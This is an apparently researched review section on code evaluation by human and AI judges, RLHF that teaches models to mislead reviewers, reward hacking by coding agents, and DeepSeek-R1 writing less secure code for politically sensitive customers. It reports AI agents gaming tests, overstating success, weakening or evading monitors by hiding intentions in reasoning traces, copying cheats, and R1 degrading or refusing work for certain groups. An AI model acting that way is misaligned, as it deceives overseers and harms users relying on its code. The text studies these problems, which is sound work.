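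The way code is presented can mislead an AI judge. When Liu and colleagues left the comments in the code, two judges they had trained without comments became less accurate on correctness, falling from 63.0% to 59.1% and from 59.5% to 53.3%. They suggest that confident comments make faulty code look sound. A judge trained with comments also did badly, at 52.1%, so the unfamiliar format may not explain the drop.

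Everyday programming is harder for AI judges to evaluate than these clear-cut pairs. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, tested 13 judges on choices that developers had made while using AI tools. They used about 500 choices from each of three settings: completing code as the developer types, answering questions in a chat, and editing a selected passage on request. To find out what drove the choices, the researchers had a model score each pair on qualities such as clarity and error handling, then estimated how much weight the developers and each judge gave to each quality.

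In code completion, the AI judges gave more weight than developers did to whether the code fitted the logic of the task, and less to whether it was explicit and clear. For example, one function counts, for each day's share price, how many consecutive days immediately before it had prices that were no higher. The developer chose a completion that set the first day's answer explicitly. Of the eight judges that answered consistently, five preferred a shorter version that left that answer implicit.

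The judges also undervalued clarity in edits. In chat, they overvalued explanations of the code and undervalued details specific to the user's problem. They also favoured longer explanations, while people favoured shorter ones. Another model scored these qualities, and its clarity scores may differ from a developer's. The results are correlations, so they cannot prove that any quality caused a choice.

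The AI judges predicted developers' choices poorly. Among answers that stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the two programs, the best judge agreed with the developer 68% of the time for completions, 67% for chat and 56% for edits. Guessing would give 50%. Other people did not always agree with the developer either. In samples of 30, the majority of human annotators agreed with the developer in 83% of completions, 70% of chats and 67% of edits. Some of the disagreement between judges and developers is therefore probably ordinary variation in taste.

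Many of the AI judges' answers changed when the order of the programs changed. Selene 1, a model built for judging, agreed with 67% of the chat users' choices when its answer was the same in both orders. Its accuracy across all the chat comparisons was only 24%, which implies that its answer usually changed with the order. Preferring whichever program comes first is a clear error, since nothing in the code justifies it.

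An AI judge's stated preferences are also a poor guide to which programs it picks. Mokhova and colleagues asked 13 models to choose between two descriptions, such as minimal and extensive commenting, and then between two programs that matched them. GPT-5 Mini picked the program that matched its stated preference only 25% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 27% of the time. Qwen3-8B's choices matched 90% of the time because it kept choosing the option in the same position, regardless of content. Five of the models also rated the programs on the annotators' scale, and most used the extremes far more than people did.

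Reward models can also favor longer or more heavily formatted answers. Wang and colleagues trained one only on their code comparisons and tested it on a general benchmark of chat, mathematics, code and safety. It identified the better answer 94.0% of the time when that answer was longer or more heavily formatted, but only 52.2% of the time when the worse answer was the longer or more heavily formatted one. The accuracy of a reward model trained on their multilingual comparisons fell much less, from 86.5% to 80.0%.

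The raters may have chosen longer answers because they were better in most of the pairs, rather than for their length, and the reward model may have learned to treat length as a sign of quality. That would also explain how reward models trained on human votes can favour long answers even though chat users can prefer shorter explanations than AI judges do. On the test's code problems, the model trained on code comparisons scored 65.5%, slightly below one trained on science comparisons (68.5%). Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the test measures only correctness, whereas their raters also considered comments and style.

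### Who the raters are

The published data sets disclose some of the raters' professional background but little else about them:

| Study | People who compared the code | Published background |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 18 developers | Two thirds had computer science degrees; 95% had programmed for over two years |
| Mokhova and colleagues | 73 people hired through the website Prolific | Software engineering background and a computer science degree |
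| Wang and colleagues | Raters hired through the company Scale AI | Work experience in software engineering; 25.3% in the US, 19.9% in India and 15.4% in Egypt |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Public users from over 500 internet addresses, including 15 recruited volunteers | All the volunteers had degrees, and seven had doctorates |
| Mittal and colleagues | Users of three AI programming tools | The human and programming languages they used |

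The results from the 18 developers show that general programming experience does not guarantee that a rater can recognise a vulnerability. Entry tests may not help either. Mokhova and colleagues accepted only people who correctly judged all eight trial pairs, but the task was to pick the program that had more comments, had more separate functions or needed more computation. This suited a study of taste but would not have identified people who can spot security flaws.

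These data sets also contain little evidence about how raters respond to code that treats people unequally. Mokhova and colleagues collected no demographic information, so nobody can check whether the annotators' choices varied with their sex, race or age. Wang and colleagues removed answers containing bias and stereotypes before the raters saw them. That protected the raters from offensive material, but a reward model trained on the comparisons can learn little about rejecting a function that scores people by race.

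Wang and colleagues note that the commercial developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025, but those companies' raters may have different skills and instructions from the people in these studies. A company could check its feedback by having security specialists review a sample of past comparisons and counting how often the original raters chose the more vulnerable program.

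## Training for human approval: wrong programs that convinced reviewers

A reviewer who misses some faults may still judge most programs correctly. But training a model to win that reviewer's approval can make the missed faults more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's work from before and after such training. They ran one experiment on answering questions about stories and another on programming.

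### Two easy tests as a stand-in for people

The programming experiment used DeepSeek-Coder-7B, an open code model with about seven billion parameters, and APPS, a public collection of difficult algorithmic problems. Each problem has a written description, a reference solution and unit tests (34 on average). The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. They first fine-tuned the model on reference solutions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems.

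Training a reward model would have required a large set of human verdicts on such programs, and none existed. The researchers therefore ran a pilot study to see how their reviewers worked. The reviewers often relied on a few simple tests they wrote themselves, about 2.4 per program, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers based the training reward on this habit. A program earned 1 if it passed the two simplest unit tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. They ranked a test as simpler if more of the original model's programs passed it.

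This reward predicted the reviewers' verdicts well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one reviewer and another. The full set of tests, which measured whether a program was correct, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the reviewers' verdicts.

The reviewers were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python. The researchers had hired 20 and dropped those who cheated or were careless in a trial round. Each reviewer had ten minutes per program, could run it on tests of their own, and did not know whether the model wrote it before or after the training. For a verdict given with full confidence, reviewers earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong.

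### More approval without more correct programs

Across 250 problems, the training barely changed how many programs were correct, but the share that reviewers approved rose by 14.3 percentage points. The reviewers' error rate rose by almost the same amount, from 31.3% to 45.7%. Approving more correct programs would have lowered the error rate, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong ones. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, reviewers approved 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones.

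Less effort does not explain the reviewers' errors. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Nine of the ten made more mistakes on the trained model's programs. But with only ten reviewers, the average increase in mistakes was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

### What the trained programs looked like

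Wrong programs from the original model typically failed a reviewer's first test. Those from the trained model could pass all three to five of a reviewer's tests, even when they were further from a correct solution. In one case, reviewers caught the mistake in the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the problem's full set of tests, but missed the mistake in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

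The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named functions that each do one part of the job) and more tangled loops and conditions. In the same example, the original program made its main decision in a short function called "check", where reviewers could easily find the fault, but the trained program had no such function. Reviewers who could not follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, which these programs often passed.

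Finally, the trained model made fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first. In one problem, the program must determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The original model's program looked up the banknotes of the previous two customers without checking that those customers existed, and reviewers noticed immediately. The trained model's program made that check and passed all five tests that its reviewer wrote, but it was still wrong. The check was an improvement, but it also removed the error that would have alerted reviewers.

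### How training finds the reviewers' mistakes

A reward can score most programs correctly and still train a model badly if its mistakes favour one kind of program. Suppose that 5% of a model's programs for a hard problem are correct, 15% are wrong but pass the two simplest tests, and 80% fail those tests. A reward based on the two tests scores 85% of the programs correctly. The other 15% are wrong but get the same reward as the correct programs.

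Another reward could also be right 85% of the time but make its mistakes at random, regardless of the program. Correct programs would then earn 0.85 on average, and wrong programs of either kind would earn 0.15. The table applies the standard trade-off between the reward and the penalty for departing from the original model, with a penalty strength of one half.

| Kind of program | Before training | After training on the two tests | After training with random mistakes |
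|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 16% | 18% |
| Wrong, but passes the two tests | 15% | 49% | 13% |
| Wrong, and fails them | 80% | 35% | 69% |

Weakening the penalty lets training go further and widens the difference. The share of correct programs would approach 100% with random mistakes but could never exceed 25% with the two-test reward, where the other 75% would be wrong programs that pass.

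Correct programs still become more common in this example, but they barely did in the experiment. One possible reason is that the calculation treats each problem separately, while real training adjusts parameters that the model uses for every problem. If most of the rewarded programs for hard problems are wrong, training reinforces whatever they have in common, such as handling only the easy cases. The model may then do the same on problems it could have solved.

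The reviewers wrote their own tests, which the model never saw in training. The model was trained to write programs that passed two simple tests, and its programs probably passed the reviewers' tests too because those covered similar easy cases. It could have this effect without representing the reviewers or intending to deceive them, so "mislead" in the paper's title describes an effect on people. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on this one.

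### The control with a complete reward

In an experiment described in an appendix, Wen and colleagues changed the reward so that a program earned 1 only if it passed all the unit tests for its problem. Reviewers then judged programs for 160 of the 250 problems. This time, correctness rose. Approval of wrong programs increased much less than with the two-test reward, and the reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy better.

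This is good evidence that the incomplete reward caused most of the original effect. The network and its earlier training data were the same in both experiments, so neither can explain the difference. Reinforcement learning seems to produce fewer convincing errors when the reward covers more of what makes a program correct. The rise in correctness also makes it less likely that a fault in the training software prevented improvement in the first experiment.

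Despite the paper's title, the programming model was not trained on human verdicts, so the control does not show how much a reward model trained on real votes would mislead reviewers. A commercial reward model might learn some of the same weaknesses, but it would also respond to other qualities, such as comments and explanations, and developers could combine it with thorough tests.

### Objections and a partial replication

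Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the published training code. They found that it cut off the descriptions of roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the model's answers to 384 tokens. The missing text could have led the model to write complicated programs that tried to cover unstated requirements, and the token limit could have encouraged dense code. Either would be another explanation for the poor readability.

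The control experiment probably had the same limits, and if so, they cannot explain why its results were so different. Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if these problems accounted for most of the effect in programming, but they did not retrain the programming model.

Chandna and colleagues did retrain a model for the question-answering experiment, where the flaws were worse. The original model had seen only the beginning of each story, and the reward model had seen none of the story. In about 88% of cases, the beginning did not contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and revised the prompts, training raised accuracy to over 70%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correct answers. They did not repeat the tests with people. They say the original researchers defended the limited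 information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. Chandna and colleagues accept that training for approval can mislead people but think the published effects are probably much too large.

The developers in Liu and colleagues' study spent less than ten minutes, on average, judging which of two programs was correct, so the ten-minute limit is less of a concern. The model's size is a more serious limitation. A stronger model could solve more of the problems, leaving less reward to gain from plausible mistakes, but its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot. The tasks were self-contained puzzles, so the experiment does not show whether training for approval makes ordinary software less secure.

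### How often agents cheat in 2026

Developers now train coding agents largely on automatic checks, which can be incomplete in the same way as the two-test reward. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that reinforcement learning can lead to reward hacking unless developers design the training tasks carefully. In tests of finished agents, researchers usually measure this as cheating, where an agent satisfies a check without doing the task as intended.

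In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
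| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gave the figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

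Training capable agents evidently does not have to lead to frequent cheating. Cheating rates vary greatly even within one company, from 8.0% to 62.8% among Google's three models in the table. The rates do not show which part of training caused the difference, and they cover ordinary agent tasks in general, not just programming.

It is unclear whether greater capability leads to more cheating. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) describes two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, though each had one model family as an exception. A third study found the opposite. The evidence that reinforcement learning contributes to cheating is somewhat better. In one experiment that Rogero cites, as training progressed, OpenAI's o3 increasingly favoured what it predicted the grading program would reward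 over what people wanted.

General instructions do little to prevent cheating, just as they do little to prevent insecure code. Rogero reproduces results from 2025 in which the evaluator METR tried several prompts on one task. The agent cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt, and adding a request not to cheat didn't change the rate. Asking it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended raised the rate to 95%.

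Agents also copy cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no earlier work to copy, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had not.

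Coding agents also cheat outside tests. Rogero cites an analysis in which the research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the monitoring of their work. Transluce found a flagrant or highly consequential case in nearly 2% of the sessions.

Any measured rate of cheating depends on how much of the cheating is detected. UK AISI (2026) used a language model to review each agent's reasoning and actions for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and treats the results as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that people and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting cheating, and uses tasks in which software can detect certain kinds automatically.

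### AI critics for human reviewers

One response to reviewers' mistakes is to give them a second model that looks for faults in the code. OpenAI's CriticGPT reads a request and the code written for it, then comments on particular lines (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). In one published example, ChatGPT had written a check to keep a program from opening files outside a permitted folder, and CriticGPT flagged the check as insecure.

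The researchers trained CriticGPT with human feedback, which could have taught it to write criticism that merely sounded convincing. To reduce that risk, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and record each change. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew of at least one real bug, they could more easily tell whether a critique had found something important.

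Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. This preference is also a measure of approval, so the number of bugs found is better evidence. CriticGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience. Those contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, five times the limit in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, so extra time alone does not make reviewers reliable.

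CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless". Most of the tasks did not involve code, but the errors show that wrong approvals enter the data used to train commercial models.

CriticGPT sometimes reports bugs that do not exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject good code. Its longer critiques found more real bugs but also included more false ones and more trivial complaints. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, they found about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own, which suggests that they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

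Later results show that catching a fault may not be enough. In one of Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, even though the rejection should have warned them that cheating would fail. A critic that only reports to a person also leaves the model's behavior unchanged, so developers may want to use the critic's verdicts as a training reward.

The model could then learn to exploit the critic's mistakes, as DeepSeek-Coder apparently did with the two tests. Rogero similarly describes how, when developers added a monitor of the reasoning trace to the training reward, models could learn to hide their intentions in the trace and keep cheating. A developer who trains with one critic therefore needs a different critic, or human reviewers with plenty of time, to judge the finished model.

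## DeepSeek-R1: less secure code after politically sensitive words

Developers train models to follow company policy and the law as well as raters' preferences, and Chinese law covers political content. In November 2025 the US security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned certain groups or places that are politically sensitive in China, even though the programs had nothing to do with politics.

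### CrowdStrike's experiment

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters that anyone can download. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests run on the downloadable version, so that filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas, including databases, web development and cryptography. Before each task they gave the model a system prompt, a standing instruction that applies to whatever the user asks. The plain version told the model only that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added who the code was for, such as a financial institution, and a place or group, such as Taiwan, the Uyghurs or Islamic State. Each model attempted every task five times with each of the 121 combinations,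 for a total of 30,250 prompts.

With the plain system prompt, 19% of R1's answers were vulnerable. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, gives 16% for a Western open model in the same test. When the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's figure rose 8.2 percentage points to 27.2%. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Each combination produced 250 answers, so the difference is about 20 programs.

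In one published example, R1 wrote secure PHP code to handle PayPal payments when given the plain system prompt. When the customer was a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the program and read users' data in an unsafe way. The code was not valid PHP, although R1's response described it as following "PayPal's best practices".

In a follow-up test, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community. The site had a sign-up form, a database and an administrator's page, but didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe vulnerabilities every time. In 35% of the versions, R1 hashed passwords insecurely or not at all. Websites R1 built for a football fan club had much milder flaws. CrowdStrike does not say how many sites of either kind it examined.

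### Refusals after a complete plan

R1 refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Western models almost always wrote the code.

The reasoning traces before these refusals contained detailed plans for the program, often with system requirements and pieces of code. Some also contained remarks that Falun Gong was a sensitive group and that helping it might break a policy, followed by more technical work. The final answer was a one-sentence apology. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". Since no outside filter was running, the refusals must have come from the model, though this does not show which stage of training produced them.

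### How far the figures can be trusted

The comparison behind the 27.2% figure changed two things at once, because the plain system prompt mentioned neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. A fairer comparison would use a prompt that mentions an industrial control system but no location. CrowdStrike doesn't publish the rate for such a prompt, so readers cannot tell how much of the increase was due to Tibet. Uren suspects that the report selected particularly bad results, and notes that it gives no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other prompts about Tibet.

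With 121 combinations, some large gaps would appear by chance. If the answers were independent and the added phrase had no effect, two sets of 250 would still differ by at least 8.2 points, in either direction, about 3% of the time. That is three or four of the 120 comparisons with the plain prompt. The comparisons are more precise than this calculation assumes, because both sets used the same tasks.

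CrowdStrike says that several phrases had statistically significant effects, and that mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet led to significantly less secure code. Those three topics would be unlikely to stand out together by chance. But CrowdStrike does not explain its statistical tests or say whether it corrected for the large number of comparisons.

An AI judge scored each answer's vulnerability from 1 to 5. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a human annotator also scored. Random mistakes by the judge would tend to shrink a real difference rather than create one. If it classified 91% of both secure and vulnerable programs correctly, an observed gap of 8.2 points would imply a true gap of 10. The results would be misleading if the judge were harsher on programs that mentioned Tibet or the Uyghurs, and the overall accuracy figure cannot rule that out.

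CrowdStrike does not name the two Western models it used for comparison, and it publishes their results only for prompts without the added phrases. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) wrote that Western models could also show small declines with the same terms. Without figures for the Western models with the phrases added, it is hard to say how much of the effect is specific to R1. Like Veracode, CrowdStrike sells security products.

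### Tests of later models

*What's in America's Code?*, published in May 2026 by the US government contractor Booz Allen, is the closest follow-up. It tested four newer Chinese models and one American model using CrowdStrike's form of system prompt. The first column of figures shows how each model's vulnerability score changed when the customer was a US government agency. The second shows how often the model refused government coding tasks on subjects sensitive in China, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

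| Model | Change in vulnerability score | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (US) | −18% | 2% |

The Chinese models differed considerably from one another. Kimi's code did not get worse, and it had the lowest overall vulnerability score of all five models. Code from DeepSeek's newer model, V4-Pro, changed very little. But the table concerns a US agency, and Booz Allen gives no separate vulnerability figure for its prompt about Tibet, so the study doesn't show whether V4-Pro still has the problem that CrowdStrike reported in R1.

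The sample was also small. According to Booz Allen's technical appendix, refusals left only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs to score. That averages less than one answer for each combination of five models, eight tasks and 27 system prompts, although the researchers repeated some tests up to 15 times. The appendix also reports that the Chinese models refused the China-related version of its paired tasks "in all cases", which is hard to reconcile with an 8% refusal rate for DeepSeek.

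Booz Allen, which sells AI evaluation services, found no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws intentionally, but still recommended that the US ban these models from government work and critical infrastructure. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that the prompts were unnatural and that the evidence did not support the causal claims or a conclusion about Chinese models as a class. DeepSeek and the makers of the other three Chinese models did not respond to Fox News's requests for comment.

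How researchers access a model can affect such tests. A Booz Allen representative told Fox News that the team used the Chinese models online, although the report also mentions locally hosted copies. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of requests for political messages, Moonshot's online service blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before its model Kimi K3 could answer. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), R1's answers on China-sensitive topics differed from those of a mostly Western group of models, but answers from the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not.

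### Chinese content rules and emergent misalignment

China's rules for generative AI services require them to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that could incite subversion or undermine national unity. CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek may have added training steps to comply, and that R1 learned to associate words such as "Falun Gong" and "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics. Those associations might have made its code worse whenever the words appeared. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code.

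This explanation relies on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour much more widely. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and afterwards the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. This happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

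When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the wider effect largely disappeared, so the code alone could not explain it. One interpretation is that training on bad answers teaches a model what kind of author it is supposed to be, and that it then writes like that author on every subject. Codex similarly matched the quality of the code in its prompt, but fine-tuning makes the change last.

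In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers compared models' internal activity before and after such fine-tuning and found patterns corresponding to malicious characters. One of these patterns largely controlled the effect. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

The finding by Betley and colleagues only partly fits R1. They trained models on insecure code and saw bad behaviour elsewhere, whereas CrowdStrike's explanation would require political training to cause insecure code. Betley's models also misbehaved on ordinary questions, while R1 wrote fairly secure code unless the prompt contained politically sensitive words. A model could learn such a narrow association, but Betley's main result does not show that political tuning produces one.

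Emergent misalignment is also less predictable than the first results suggested. When Nadaf repeated the training on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model gave misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases after training on insecure code and in 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version, which was expected to cause less misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping the fine-tuning early let models learn the task without becoming misaligned.

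### Other explanations

CrowdStrike's explanation has several rivals. They differ in when the problem should first appear and which phrases should cause it:

| Explanation | Before tuning | Phrases that should make code worse |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect of political tuning | No gap | Topics covered by the tuning, such as Tibet |
| Associations in the training corpus | Gap already present | Topics that the corpus links with hostility or poor code |
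| Partial refusal | No gap | Any group the model often refuses to help |
| Unusual context | Gap probably present | Any odd phrase, political or not |
| Deliberate design | No gap | Customers that somebody wants to attack |

Partial refusal would mean that training a model to refuse some requests also makes its work worse on requests it accepts. CrowdStrike's tests offer some support for this. According to an earlier Tom's Hardware report on them, R1's code for Islamic State had nearly twice as many flaws as it would otherwise have had. Western developers also train models not to help terrorists, so this result can be explained without a cause specific to Chinese politics.

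Booz Allen published a suggestive example from MiniMax, though one example cannot establish a pattern. The model's trace included a rule against helping with military systems, but the model still wrote the air-defence code. The code was worse than usual and imported six libraries that did not exist. CrowdStrike could test for partial refusal using the answers it already has, by checking whether R1's code was worst for the groups it refused most often and in answers whose traces showed hesitation.

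A training corpus could also link political topics with particular attitudes, even if the model had no political tuning. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) describes a test that asked a US model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.91 when the question was in simplified Chinese characters, which mainland China uses. The probability was 0.06 for the same sentence in traditional characters, which Taiwan uses, and 0.03 in English.

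Text from mainland China could explain that contrast, but Chinese tuning could also have reached this Nemotron model through the output of a DeepSeek model, which Nvidia has used to train another Nemotron model. Nemotron also showed almost none of this bias in English, the language of CrowdStrike's added phrases.

Another experiment gives less support to the corpus explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, identified web documents about villains and domination that were linked to the internal patterns behind emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably produce the misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers made from the same content did. This suggests that training on example answers matters more than training on documents about a subject. However, fine-tuning on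 some documents differs from training on an entire corpus.

An unusual context could also lower code quality in general. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) told two models the user's nationality, gender and experience before giving them programming contest puzzles. Compared with a neutral prompt, the share of correct programs fell by an average of 1.54 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro but rose for GPT-OSS-120B. Irrelevant details can therefore change a model's code, but they don't always make it worse. The researchers found no systematic effect on security, though contest puzzles offer few chances to write the kinds of vulnerability CrowdStrike looked for.

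Deliberate design is the explanation with the least support. CrowdStrike's results do not show that DeepSeek knew about the problem and built it in, although VentureBeat asserted this. Invalid PHP code would be poor sabotage, because the customer would notice that it did not run. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, told Fox News that intentional triggers of this kind were "pretty implausible" and that a side effect of tuning for Chinese government positions was more likely. Booz Allen's results for US agencies are closer to what sabotage would produce, but a learned hostility towards the US government would produce the same results.

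### Comparing the model before and after tuning

DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, a pre-trained model that is also public, so researchers could compare the two. V3-Base does not reliably follow instructions, so they would have to put the customer's name in a comment at the top of an unfinished program and have both models continue it.

If V3-Base already wrote less secure code for Tibetan customers, the likely cause would be the corpus or the unusual context. If only R1 did so, the cause would be the later training, but it would still be unclear whether the less secure code was a side effect of political tuning, a partial refusal or deliberate design. To find out, DeepSeek would have to repeat the tuning without the political examples or publish the examples it used.

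CrowdStrike also tested a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. This model showed largely the same biases as R1, often in more extreme form. Llama has a different architecture and learned from a different corpus, so the result suggests that the model acquired the biases from R1's answers. Most of the biases that Itzhak and colleagues studied came from the base model instead. CrowdStrike gives no figures for the Llama-based model and does not say whether the original Llama had the same biases.

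The nearest published test of removing the bias used Qwen3-Coder. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports that the company Hirundo had the model build a web service for storing users' secrets, changing only the customer. Hirundo then attacked each service, a more direct test than having an AI judge read the code. Services for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. The gap disappeared after Hirundo altered the model's parameters to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party.

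Hirundo built 190 services for each of these customers with each version of the model. If half of the services for the Chinese contractor were hackable, chance alone would produce a 19% relative gap about 6% of the time. The same gap would be stronger evidence if the underlying rate were higher. The main comparison used a single programming task. Hirundo sells this kind of alteration.

Luria writes that the experiment proves the vulnerability is in the model's weights. Any consistent difference in a model that runs without outside filters must be in its weights, but that does not show whether the corpus or later tuning put it there. Removing a behaviour also does not necessarily undo the training that caused it. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* found that removing a model's refusals left its bias about Taiwan in place.

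A more precise method would adjust one internal pattern at a time. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified patterns in R1 and Qwen3 associated with Chinese government positions and varied their strength while the models answered political questions. Researchers could do the same while a model writes code for different customers. They should include customers with no political significance, because a change that made the model ignore every customer's identity would also close the gap in code security.
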